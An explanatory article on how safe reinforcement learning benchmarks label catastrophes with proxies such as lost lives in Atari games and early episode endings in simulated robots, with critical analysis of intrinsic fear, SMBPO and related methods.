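# Proxy labels for catastrophic failure in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

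## What counts as a catastrophe, and why do benchmarks use stand-ins?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors are too harmful to make even while learning. For example, a robot that works among people must learn to avoid injuring them without first injuring someone. Researchers test their methods mostly on benchmarks, which are games and physics simulators that any laboratory can run. Nothing in these benchmarks causes real harm, so researchers measure safety by picking an event that the software can detect, such as a lost life in a game or a fall in a simulator, and counting it as a catastrophe.

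A catastrophe is an outcome that a system's designers consider unacceptable even once, as opposed to merely poor performance. A proxy label is a signal the environment can compute, such as a lost life, that researchers use to mark a catastrophe. The literature also contains several competing definitions of catastrophe, which differ on whether a robot falling over counts as one.

### A walking robot

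One standard test problem is a two-legged robot learning to walk, described on the *Walker2D* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, a widely used library of such problems. The agent is the learning program that controls the robot. The environment is everything the agent acts on, here the robot's body, the floor and the physics. At each step, which covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives the state as 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and the speeds of the body and joints. It then chooses an action, which consists of six torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint. The environment returns a reward: 1 point if the robot is still "healthy", plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from states, and the agent learns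 by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

An episode is one run from start to end. The walker's episode terminates when the torso leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres in height, when it tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees), or when any number in the state stops being finite because the simulation has broken down. Otherwise, the software truncates the episode after 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines termination as an ending caused by reaching a state in the task after which the agent can earn no more reward, and truncation as an ending imposed by a condition outside the task, when the agent could still have earned more.

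The difference matters because most learning methods estimate the worth of one state from the estimated worth of the next. Write *Q(s, a)* for the total future reward the agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *γ* for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For an ordinary step, and also for a step at which the time limit struck, the agent moves its estimate towards

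$$r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a).$$

After a termination, the second part drops out and only $r_t$ remains. Older versions of the library reported both endings through a single "done" signal, and much code treated them alike. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a popular tutorial topic handled the two cases correctly.

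Neither termination nor truncation is the same as failure. Termination covers reaching the goal as well as falling down. The foundation counts a robot going out of bounds as truncation, although in a real building that might be the event the designers fear.

### Keeping cost apart from reward

So far the only thing that discourages the robot from a dangerous gait is lost reward. A designer could subtract a penalty for danger, but nobody can calculate the right penalty beforehand, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out. If it is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe the agent may learn nothing. They recommend a separate cost signal, a number given at each step that records unsafe behaviour, and a limit on its total. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

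$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here *π* is the policy, *r* the reward, *c* the cost and *d* the limit. The agent should find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most *d*.

"Expected" means an average over episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an outcome that is unacceptable even once. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a fast new benchmark of simulated robots, sets the limit *d* at 25. Suppose that each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and that later costs are not discounted. A robot that takes 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode meets the limit. So does a robot that takes no unsafe steps in 39 episodes out of 40 and is unsafe at every step of the other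 one.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including stricter ones than a limit on expected cost. One caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode, and others require the cost to stay within bounds with probability 1. The probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that number to 0.01 guarantees a probability of at most 1%, whereas a limit of 25 guarantees nothing about the probability. Most benchmark papers nevertheless limit expected cost, which suits existing learning algorithms best because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward.

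### Rival definitions of catastrophe

A CMDP needs a cost signal, so someone has to decide which events carry a cost. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses the usual approach in control engineering, in which the designer specifies a set of unsafe states and the system is safe if it never enters that set. This approach doesn't specify how the designer should choose the set.

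*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) defines catastrophes as states that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should visit rarely or never. Its "intrinsic fear" is a penalty for coming near them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), in which people blocked an agent's dangerous actions, relies on human judgement instead. It defines a catastrophic action as one "that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances", including the first minute of training. Under this definition, a car that is still learning may drive slowly but may not hit a pedestrian.

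An older definition, from industrial control, appears in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, where Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues call a transition between states fatal if its reward falls below a threshold *τ*. Their example is a gas turbine in which high output can set off a damaging "humming". The reward rises with fuel and drops steeply with humming, and *τ* is −1. Lipton and colleagues later restated this definition loosely as a threshold on the return, the total reward over many steps. That is a different test, because the total can be good even when one step is ruinous.

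Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. A policy is *δ*-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at an arbitrary moment, some return policy can bring it back with probability at least *δ*. For a model helicopter, this means that it can still land safely with that probability whenever the experimenters end the flight. They apply the test to whole policies and show by a counterexample that a list of bad states is not enough. The same action in the same state can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, because the danger may depend on how often the agent repeats it.

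Applied to the walker, these definitions give four different answers.

| Source | What the definition classifies | Is the walker's fall a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues | A state | Yes, since a good walker hardly ever falls |
| Saunders and colleagues | An action | Only if the overseer finds the action behind it unacceptable |
| Hans and colleagues | One step, by its reward | Not reliably, with the reward of this robot |
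| Moldovan and Abbeel | A policy | Only if the robot cannot get up again, and this happens too often |

The third row follows from simple arithmetic. A robot that pitches forward at 2 metres per second loses the 1-point health bonus when it falls but still earns about 2 points for speed. A robot that stands still earns about 1. Any threshold that labelled this fall a catastrophe would therefore label standing still a catastrophe too. The definition works for the turbine because its designers, unlike the walker's, had included the damage in the reward.

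The fourth row depends on a software setting. By default, a fall ends the episode, which makes it irreversible. If that option is off, the simulation continues, and a fall is reversible for a robot that can stand up again. Ray and colleagues also object that this definition rules out irreversible good actions along with bad ones. If a robot climbs down a ledge to its goal and cannot climb back, the descent would count as a catastrophe even though the robot is undamaged. Taken literally, the definition from Lipton and colleagues is also too broad, because it would include standing still, which an optimal walker rarely does. They avoid the problem by assuming that the designer already knows which states are catastrophes.

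In the sense closest to everyday use, a catastrophe is harm that nobody can repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) uses the word this way and gives the crash of a robotic vehicle as an example. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that such errors need separate treatment because a car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

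Two papers from 2026 define catastrophe by a policy's performance rather than by single events. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls performance catastrophic when it drops below some threshold between that of a policy chosen in complete ignorance and that of a policy that skilfully pursues an unrelated goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also requires performance below a baseline and treats catastrophe as a matter of degree. An occasional fall would not count as a catastrophe by this standard. Even a robot that falls in every episode might do no worse than the ignorant baseline, since a walker with random torques also soon falls over.

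### Why simulators need a stand-in

Human judgement and irreparable harm best fit the idea of "unacceptable even once", but a simulator contains neither. Saunders and colleagues say that Atari games have no catastrophic actions, because researchers do not care if their agents die millions of times while learning. They therefore had to stipulate some, and in Pong they chose moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, which does no damage in the ordinary game. The walker's software sets the robot back on its feet after every fall, so even the worst episode has no lasting effect except on what the agent has learned.

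The volume of data also makes human labeling impractical. Tomilin and colleagues train each agent for 500 million steps. At the walker's 0.008 seconds a step, a person watching around the clock in real time would need about 46 days to label one training run, and their full evaluation takes trillions of steps. Saunders and colleagues had people watch for four and a half hours per game before a trained classifier took over. The practical alternative is a check that a computer can perform at every step. The documentation of mujocolab, a current robot simulator, lists ready-made functions that test whether the robot has tilted past a set angle, whether its body has sunk below a set height, and whether the physics has produced invalid numbers.

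Readers also need to be able to compare results across papers. Ray and colleagues complained that different papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to tell which methods were promising. One of the metrics in their own benchmark, Safety Gym, is the cost rate, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. Cost rates are comparable only if every laboratory uses the same rule to decide which events count, so a crude rule that all of them can run has an advantage over a careful judgement that only one can make.

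### The label as a classifier

A proxy label classifies events as catastrophic or not, so it can produce false positives and false negatives. Both errors could occur if the walker's termination rule were used as the label on a real robot.

| | The rule marks a catastrophe | The rule marks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable harm occurs** | Correct: the robot topples onto someone | Missed failure (false negative): the robot stays upright but kicks a bystander |
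| **No such harm occurs** | False alarm (false positive): the robot ducks below 0.8 metres to pass under a beam | Correct: the robot walks on |

Both errors enter the published figure. Let *p* be the share of episodes with a real catastrophe, *m* the share of those that the label misses, and *f* the share of harmless episodes that it marks anyway. The share of marked episodes is then

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

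If a robot causes real harm in one episode in a thousand, and a label misses a fifth of those episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the label will flag about 11 episodes in a thousand, ten of them harmless. An agent that learned to avoid only those harmless episodes would cut its reported rate by more than 90% while causing as much real harm as before. As agents get safer and the rate of real harm *p* shrinks, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged episodes.

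Researchers cannot measure *m* and *f* directly in a simulator, because the rows of the table refer to harm and no real harm occurs there. To estimate these values, they must decide what each simulated event would have meant in a real setting, which brings back the dispute over definitions.

### Three jobs for one label

Researchers use labels to teach the agent, to end the episode and to score the result. In their Atari experiments, Lipton and colleagues use the loss of a life for all three purposes. Every lost life helps train the model that predicts danger and counts as a catastrophe in the results, and the loss of the last life ends the episode.

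A benchmark can score agents on a cost they were not trained to reduce, and it can end an episode for a failure that adds nothing to that cost. Ray and colleagues, like Tomilin and colleagues, include agents that learn from reward alone, so the cost is used only to score them. In *CRAX* a fall ends the walker's episode in every task, but it adds to the cost only in the Pathway task, where the robot must also keep its feet out of hazard zones. In the Velocity task the cost comes from exceeding a speed limit. A walker that sprints and then falls stops collecting speeding costs, so the fall can keep its total under the cost limit and help it count as safe.

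## How are lost lives used as catastrophes in Atari games?

In many Atari games, the player starts with a few lives, loses one at each fatal mistake and has to stop when none is left. Lipton and colleagues used this built-in record of failure to label catastrophes in their intrinsic fear experiments. Both the learning algorithm and the games are from an earlier stage of the field, but their paper explains in detail how such a label is used in learning.

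### What the software reads from a game

The games run inside the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets a program play dozens of titles written for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. After each action, the agent receives a 210-by-160-pixel picture of the screen and a reward equal to the change in the game's score. ALE also reports whether the game is over. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual measure of performance as the sum of these rewards over an episode, which often ends when the player loses the last life.

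ALE has separate code for every supported game, which finds the score and the number of lives in the console's 128 bytes of memory. Since version 0.5.0 researchers have been able to read the number of lives through a function called `lives()`. The current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, treats any decrease in this number as a life loss. If $L_t$ is the reading after step $t$, the label is

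$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_t < L_{t-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An increase in lives gets the label 0, so an extra life earned by a high score does not cancel an earlier loss. If the player lost one life and earned another between two readings, the loss would not be recorded. This should be rare, because agents typically act on every fourth frame, or about every fifteenth of a second.

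Every death produces the same label because the counter does not record how the player died. In Road Runner, according to the Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* page, the player loses a life when the coyote catches the bird, when a truck hits it, or when it steps on a land mine or falls off a cliff.

An agent can also avoid losing lives by not playing. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and must press the fire button to serve at the start and after each lost life. Until the player serves, the screen does not change and the episode does not end. An agent that never pressed the button would score nothing, but it would never lose a life, so it would count as perfectly safe under this label.

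Some games have no lives, and for these `lives()` returns 0. *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) gives the example of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road as many times as it can before time runs out. A lost life also has no natural meaning in sports games such as Boxing and Tennis, which run to a time limit or a final score, or in board games such as chess and Othello, which end with a result. The same is true of Pong, where Saunders and colleagues marked a region of the screen as catastrophic instead. In a game without lives, the formula above would give 0 at every step, so any agent would appear perfectly safe.

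Software libraries made lost lives easy to use as a signal. The *arcade learning environment* adapter in Tensorforce, an older library, had options to penalize a lost life or to end the episode when one was lost. The Farama Foundation's *FAQ* for the current ALE strongly discourages ending episodes on a lost life, but it doesn't advise against counting lost lives as a measure of safety.

### Intrinsic fear, step by step

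Lipton and colleagues wanted to correct a weakness of the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates *Q(s, a)* with a neural network. A DQN learns from a store of past steps called the replay buffer, which usually holds only recent ones. Once the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, new examples of them stop arriving and the old ones eventually drop out. The network's estimates for dangerous states can then rise, and the policy can drift back toward those states until the agent fails again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians periodically to remember not to. A large negative reward does not solve the problem, because it leaves the buffer along with the step that received it.

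The remedy is a second network, the fear model *F*, which has its own permanent store of dangerous states. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, usually choosing the action with the highest estimated *Q* and sometimes a random one. It stores the step in the replay buffer.
2. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the preceding $k_r$ states into a danger buffer. This number is the fear radius. Earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer.
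3. The fear model trains on a sample drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. It learns to output a number *F(s)* between 0 and 1 for any state.
4. The Q-network trains on a sample from the replay buffer, with a penalty for states that the fear model rates as dangerous. Its target is

$$r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a) - \lambda F(s_{t+1}).$$

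The fear factor *λ* sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from 0 to its full value during the early part of training. (The paper's own version of this formula omits *γ*.)

The method only requires a way to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened. The fear model learns which earlier states were dangerous, so a designer can use the loss of a life as the catastrophe without knowing anything else about the game.

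Lipton and colleagues describe *F(s)* as the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within the fear radius, but the equal sampling in step 3 inflates it. Suppose that 2% of an agent's states are dangerous, and that one kind of screen makes up the same share of both buffers. That screen precedes a catastrophe 2% of the time, but the fear model's best prediction on the balanced sample is 0.5. The agent then receives half the full penalty in a state that is no more dangerous than average.

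In games with several lives, the algorithm, read literally, puts some states in both the danger buffer and the safe buffer. When the agent loses a second life, the "earlier states of the episode" added to the safe buffer include the moments just before the first loss, which are already in the danger buffer. The effect is probably small, because these states make up a tiny part of the safe buffer and a large part of the danger buffer. The overlap occurs because the procedure suits environments where a catastrophe ends the episode, and most lost lives do not end it.

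When a step ends the episode, the algorithm replaces the target with $r_t - \lambda$ without checking whether the ending was a catastrophe. A game that ended in a win would bring the same penalty as one that ended in death. The end of an episode therefore acts as a second failure label alongside the life counter, whether or not the designer intended it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Subtracting a penalty changes the problem that the agent solves, so it might learn to play badly. Theorem 1 in the paper limits the damage. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward per step under policy *π*, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the original task and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy once the penalties are in place. If $\pi^*$ is in a danger state with probability at most *ε*, then

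$$\eta(\pi^*) \ge \eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon.$$

The original best policy incurs at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in penalties, so its return after penalties is at least $\eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon$. The policy $\tilde\pi$ has the highest return after penalties, so its return is at least as high. Removing the penalties can only raise that return, so $\eta(\tilde\pi)$ is also at least $\eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon$. The same comparison gives a modest safety result. The policy $\tilde\pi$ enters danger states no more often than $\pi^*$, because its return is no higher before penalties and no lower after them.

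Suppose the best possible player of Seaquest, a submarine game, loses four lives in 1,000 decisions. With a fear radius of 5, the label marks 20 states as dangerous, so *ε* is 0.02. With the fear factor of 0.5 that Lipton and colleagues used for Atari, the loss of reward is at most 0.01 per decision.

Suppose someone chose a bad label and counted every trip to the surface in Seaquest as a catastrophe. Submarines have to surface for oxygen, so good players do it regularly. With one trip every 50 decisions and a fear radius of 30, 60% of the best player's states would count as dangerous. The theorem would then allow a loss of 0.3 per decision. A player who scores one point in every ten decisions averages only 0.1 points per decision, so even an agent that earns nothing would satisfy this bound. The first bound, 0.01, would still be a tenth of that player's score.

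The theorem depends on a label that good play rarely triggers. Lipton and colleagues state this as an assumption, which the mathematics does not test. A label that misses harmful events is in one respect worse than one that marks too many, because *ε* stays small and the guarantee looks strong even though the inequality does not cover harm outside the labelled states.

A large fear factor *λ* also weakens the bound. One of the experiments below uses *λ* = 40. At that value, the theorem would allow a loss of up to 0.8 per step, out of a possible 1, even if the best policy spent only 2% of its time in danger states.

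Theorem 1 assumes a perfect fear model. A second theorem allows for errors in a learned one and shows that the resulting loss shrinks as the number of training examples *N* grows. The underlying bound on the classifier's error rate is proportional to 3,200 divided by *N*, times a measure of the network's complexity. If that measure were 1,000, the bound would fall below 100% only after more than 3.2 million examples. The error rate measures disagreement with the label, so more data brings the fear model closer to predicting lost lives but cannot correct a label that marks the wrong events.

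### Two toy problems

Lipton and colleagues designed the game Adventure Seeker to make a DQN forget. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so it is highest at the right-hand edge, but a player who goes past either edge falls off and the episode ends. A simple policy solves the game by moving left above some threshold and right below it. The DQN quickly found a good policy but, with further training, collapsed into always moving right.

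Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs when the fear radius was 5, the fear factor was 40 and the full penalty applied after 1,000 steps. The label is as good as it can be here because the fall is the game's only failure and the software detects it without error. The result is therefore good evidence that a permanent memory of danger can prevent forgetting, but it does not test whether the method works when the label is doubtful.

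Cart-Pole is an older test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A DQN never stopped failing and settled into a constant rate of catastrophes per turn. When the researchers first added intrinsic fear, with a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing.

Lipton and colleagues then inspected the fear model's output by hand. In the bad runs, it was above zero for precisely the five moves before a catastrophe, when the pole could no longer be saved. A penalty that late cannot teach the agent much, since every available action leads to the catastrophe. In the better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the agent gradually. They settled on a radius of 20, at which intrinsic fear far outperformed the DQN.

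This finding comes from inspecting individual runs, not from a systematic comparison of radii, but the explanation is plausible. A longer radius gives the agent more time to react, but it also turns more ordinary states into danger states, which raises *ε* and weakens the theorem's guarantee on reward.

The researchers also tried a simpler way to reduce forgetting, training the DQN more often on its stored catastrophes. This version performed no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs to learn about the zone around a catastrophe as well as remember the catastrophe itself.

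### Three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5 in the Atari games Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. With this radius, the warning covered the five moves before a catastrophe, or a third of a second if the agent acted on every fourth frame. The same radius had failed in Cart-Pole, but five moves may be enough to dodge an obstacle in an Atari game.

| Environment | Event that the paper labels a catastrophe | Fear radius | Fear factor | Intrinsic fear compared with the DQN |
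|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | 5 | 40 | Falls stop within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Pole falls or cart leaves the screen | 20 | Not stated | Far better |
| Seaquest | Lost life | 5 | 0.5 | More reward, similar catastrophe rate |
| Asteroids | Lost life | 5 | 0.5 | More reward, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | Lost life | 5 | 0.5 | Learns to score, while the DQN scores nothing |

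In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must avoid colliding with them, the method worked as intended. In Seaquest, the player gains points by shooting fish and loses a life by touching one or running out of oxygen. There, the agent with intrinsic fear scored significantly more than the DQN but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a strategy in which trading lives for points is worthwhile.

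The size of the penalty makes this believable. Many Atari agents of the time treated every gain in score as a reward of 1, a practice that Machado and colleagues trace to the original DQN. If Lipton and colleagues did the same, an agent that passed through five danger states before losing a life would receive at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 in penalties. It could make up for this by shooting three more fish, as long as it had lives to spare. A penalty of this kind allows extra reward to offset a catastrophe, but no number of fish should offset an outcome that is unacceptable even once.

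The Seaquest result also shows why a rise in reward should not be used to measure safety. The penalty changed the whole learning problem, and the agent earned more reward but was no safer by the paper's own label.

### How many lives did the players have?

Lipton and colleagues write that the player has three lives in all three Atari games and that the final death ends the episode. This doesn't match the documentation for any of the games. Seaquest begins with one submarine and three in reserve, according to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, and awards another for every 10,000 points. According to the Asteroids manual on AtariAge, the player gets four spaceships, and some variations of the game add more for high scores. Lipton and colleagues may have counted only the reserves.

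For these two games, the mistake does not affect the label, which depends on decreases in lives rather than the starting number, but it does affect how to interpret a total. Anyone who plays Seaquest until the game is over loses every submarine, however good they are. A weak player who never reaches 10,000 points loses four, while a strong player who reaches 30,000 earns three more and loses seven. Counted per completed game, the stronger player would appear to cause more catastrophes, so the count is meaningful only relative to the time played.

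The serious problem is Freeway, which has no lives. The paper describes a chicken losing a life and returning to its starting place when a car hits it. In the game, the car knocks the chicken back one lane or all the way to the kerb, depending on a difficulty setting, and play ends after two minutes and 16 seconds no matter how many cars have hit it.

The paper doesn't explain how its authors labeled catastrophes in this game. If they used ALE's life counter, it read 0 throughout, so no lost life would have put a state into the danger buffer. The fear model would have had no examples of danger, leaving only the penalty for the end of the episode. If they treated the end of the episode as the catastrophe, the fear model learned to recognize the last moments before the clock ran out, which are unrelated to traffic. If they detected collisions another way, perhaps from the chicken's position,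 the label was sensible but did not represent a lost life.

Lipton and colleagues call the improvement on Freeway the most dramatic of their results. Over a few thousand episodes, the DQN never scored a point, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. They attribute this to the extra guidance from the penalty. That explanation makes sense if the label marked collisions, because an agent that learns to dodge cars will reach the other side more often. It is hard to see how the agent could have learned to cross from either of the other two labels. The Freeway result cannot be counted as evidence for life loss as a safety signal without knowing which label the experiment used.

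## How are early episode endings used as catastrophes in simulators?

Many simulated robots come with a rule that ends the episode early when something goes wrong, such as a fall. Safety researchers label these early endings as catastrophes and measure safety by how many occur during training.

### What ends an episode

The standard test robots belong to the Gymnasium library and run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the Hopper, a torso on a single leg, starts with its torso 1.25 metres above the ground. The episode ends if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres, "usually meaning that it has fallen". It also ends if the torso leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or if any joint angle or speed reaches 100 in either direction. The two-legged walker can lean five times as far, so a 15-degree tilt ends a Hopper episode but not a walker episode.

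The robotics library MushroomRL includes a version of the four-legged Ant modelled on Gymnasium's. Its *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* sets a height range of 0.2 to 1.0 metres but no limit on tilt, so an ant lying on its back would still count as healthy if its torso stayed within that range. The Half Cheetah, a flat running robot with one front and one back leg, has no failure rule. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, it never terminates, so every episode lasts the full 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.

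| Robot | Allowed torso height | Allowed tilt | Bonus per healthy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Above 0.7 m | Less than 0.2 radians | 1 |
| Walker2d | 0.8 to 2.0 m | Up to 1 radian | 1 |
| Ant | 0.2 to 1.0 m | No limit | 1 |
| Half Cheetah | No limit | No limit | None |

These robots also change between versions of the library. Before version 5, the Hopper and the walker received the bonus even on the step when they fell. The walker's right foot also had about half the friction of its left foot, 0.9 against 1.9, until the Farama Foundation made them equal in version 5. Fall counts from before and after version 5 therefore come from slightly different robots.

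### Falls as safety violations

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) used early episode endings to test Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). The method suits dangers that an agent can avoid by looking a short way ahead, as a driver can brake in time for a pedestrian. The designer supplies a function that identifies unsafe states, and the method learns to predict how the robot will move.

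SMBPO trains several neural networks on the robot's past steps. The networks predict ten steps ahead under the current policy, starting from states the robot has visited. These predictions make up 90% of the data from which the agent learns. The method penalizes each predicted violation by an amount calculated from the range of rewards seen so far. The agent can therefore learn from falls that have only been predicted.

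In their tests on the Hopper, Ant and Humanoid robots, Thomas and colleagues kept the usual termination condition, which they described as the robot falling over. The fourth robot, the Half Cheetah, had no such condition, so they added one that ends the episode if the cheetah's head touches the ground. The original reward depends only on forward speed and the size of the torques, so a cheetah could flip over and keep earning reward as long as it kept sliding forward.

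They compared SMBPO with six other methods and ran each one five times:

- MBPO, the algorithm on which SMBPO builds, has the same predictive networks but no penalty for violations.
- MBPO+bonus is the same algorithm with the bonus for staying alive restored to the reward.
- Recovery RL switches to a backup policy when it predicts a violation.
- Lagrangian relaxation limits the risk through a penalty that it adjusts during training.
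- SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning, also adjusts a penalty and rejects actions that it rates as too risky.
- Reward constrained policy optimization subtracts the predicted risk from the reward.

The last four methods have no model of how the robot moves. SMBPO earned at least as much reward as these four, with a fraction of their violations. MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations. Thomas and colleagues plot reward against the running total of violations but don't state the totals in the text, so their results rank the methods without giving exact failure rates.

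The ranking supports the claim that prediction helps an agent avoid an event the designer can specify exactly. For the Hopper, that event includes every lean of more than 11 degrees, even if the robot would have recovered.

### The bonus for staying alive

Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus for staying healthy from the Hopper, Ant and Humanoid tasks because it would have put the safety objective into the reward. The bonus is a large part of the total reward. The library sets the Hopper's reward threshold at 3,800, and a robot that stays up for all 1,000 steps collects 1,000 points from the bonus alone.

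A bonus for every step before a fall has the same effect as a penalty for falling. Suppose that a robot receives a bonus *b* at each step until it falls at step *T*. Its discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (r_t + b) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \;-\; \gamma^T\frac{b}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. The other terms are the ordinary reward minus a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of the fall. With a bonus of $b = 1$ and the discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ used in these experiments, the penalty is 100.

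SMBPO's penalty has the same form, with a constant *C* in place of *b*. For the Hopper and the Ant, MBPO+bonus therefore has the same objective as SMBPO with *C* fixed at 1. Comparing the two on these tasks tests two sizes of the same penalty rather than a safe method against an unsafe one. Thomas and colleagues also ran SMBPO with several fixed values of *C*. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

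If a study adds a fall count to a standard robot but leaves the survival bonus in the reward, an agent described as learning from "reward alone" already has an incentive to stay upright. Its fall count is therefore a poor baseline for an agent with no regard for safety. Removing the bonus takes out the part of the reward whose only purpose is survival, but the agent still has a reason to avoid falling, because a fallen robot loses the forward reward it could still have earned.

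### The same robots with a risk classifier

Zhang and Guo (2022) reused the four robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* to test a method that has no predictive model of movement. They assigned a cost of 1 to unsafe states and 0 to all others. They set the cost limit to 0, which is closer to treating an unsafe state as unacceptable even once than the limit of 25 in the benchmark *CRAX*.

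Their difficulty was a shortage of safe examples. A step that leads to a fall is easy to label afterwards, but nobody can be sure that any other step would never have led to one. Their classifier *F* therefore learns to tell steps on the way to a fall from steps in general. From its output, they calculate the risk of a state *s* and action *a*:

$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid s, a) = \frac{F(s,a)}{1 - F(s,a)}.$$

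An output of one third, for example, means a risk of 50%. The method restricts *F* to values between 0 and 0.5 so that the risk cannot exceed 100%. It subtracts a multiple of the risk from the reward at every step, and it stops the episode if the risk for the next step exceeds 90%.

Zhang and Guo ran each method three times for a million steps. Their method did slightly worse than SMBPO on the Ant and the Cheetah but better on the Hopper and the Humanoid. Both methods clearly outperformed Lagrangian relaxation and reward constrained policy optimization.

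The early stop makes the comparison with SMBPO hard to interpret. When the classifier predicts a fall with more than 90% confidence, the simulator resets the robot, so the fall that would probably have followed is not counted. A real robot that was already toppling would keep falling. SMBPO has no such stop, so the new method's count may be low partly because it ends episodes just before a fall could be recorded.

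The two papers also describe the label differently. Zhang and Guo say they follow the earlier set-up, but they describe the head rule as applying to the Humanoid and say the Cheetah commits a violation when it falls over. This may be a mistake in the description, since code that followed the earlier set-up would apply the head rule to the Cheetah. If they did change the rules, two of the four comparisons use different definitions of failure from the original experiments.

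They also combine the results from all four robots into one score, which divides the share of the maximum return that a method achieves by its number of violations. A method that doubles both its return and its violations keeps the same score, which is reasonable for ordinary costs but not for catastrophes.

### A separate failure for each task

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defined a catastrophic failure separately for each of five simulated tasks. Every failure ended the episode, which otherwise lasted 500 steps.

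| Task | What counts as a catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| A point-like robot crosses a plane with traps | It spends 25 steps of one episode inside traps |
| A simulated car does the same | As above |
| A robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal | The block topples |
| A robot arm pushes a block within a boundary | The block's centre leaves an area of 15 by 35 cm |
| A four-legged Laikago robot walks | The robot falls |

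The boundary rule is much stricter than the trap rule, which lets a car drive through traps for 24 steps in every episode without a recorded failure. The block has a base of 5 by 5 cm, and the work area in the companion toppling task measures 20 by 40 cm. If the boundary is centred in an area of that size, an upright block triggers the rule when its side only just reaches the edge of the area and its centre is still 2.5 cm inside.

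The method trains a "safety critic", a network that estimates the probability of failure after each action. Training deliberately raises the estimate for actions the agent has little experience of. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and looks for one with an estimated risk below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

When an episode ends at the first failure, the agent can fail at most once per episode, so the expected number of failures per episode equals the probability of failure. The cost limit therefore caps that probability. The main comparisons used a limit of 0.03, which allows three failed episodes in a hundred.

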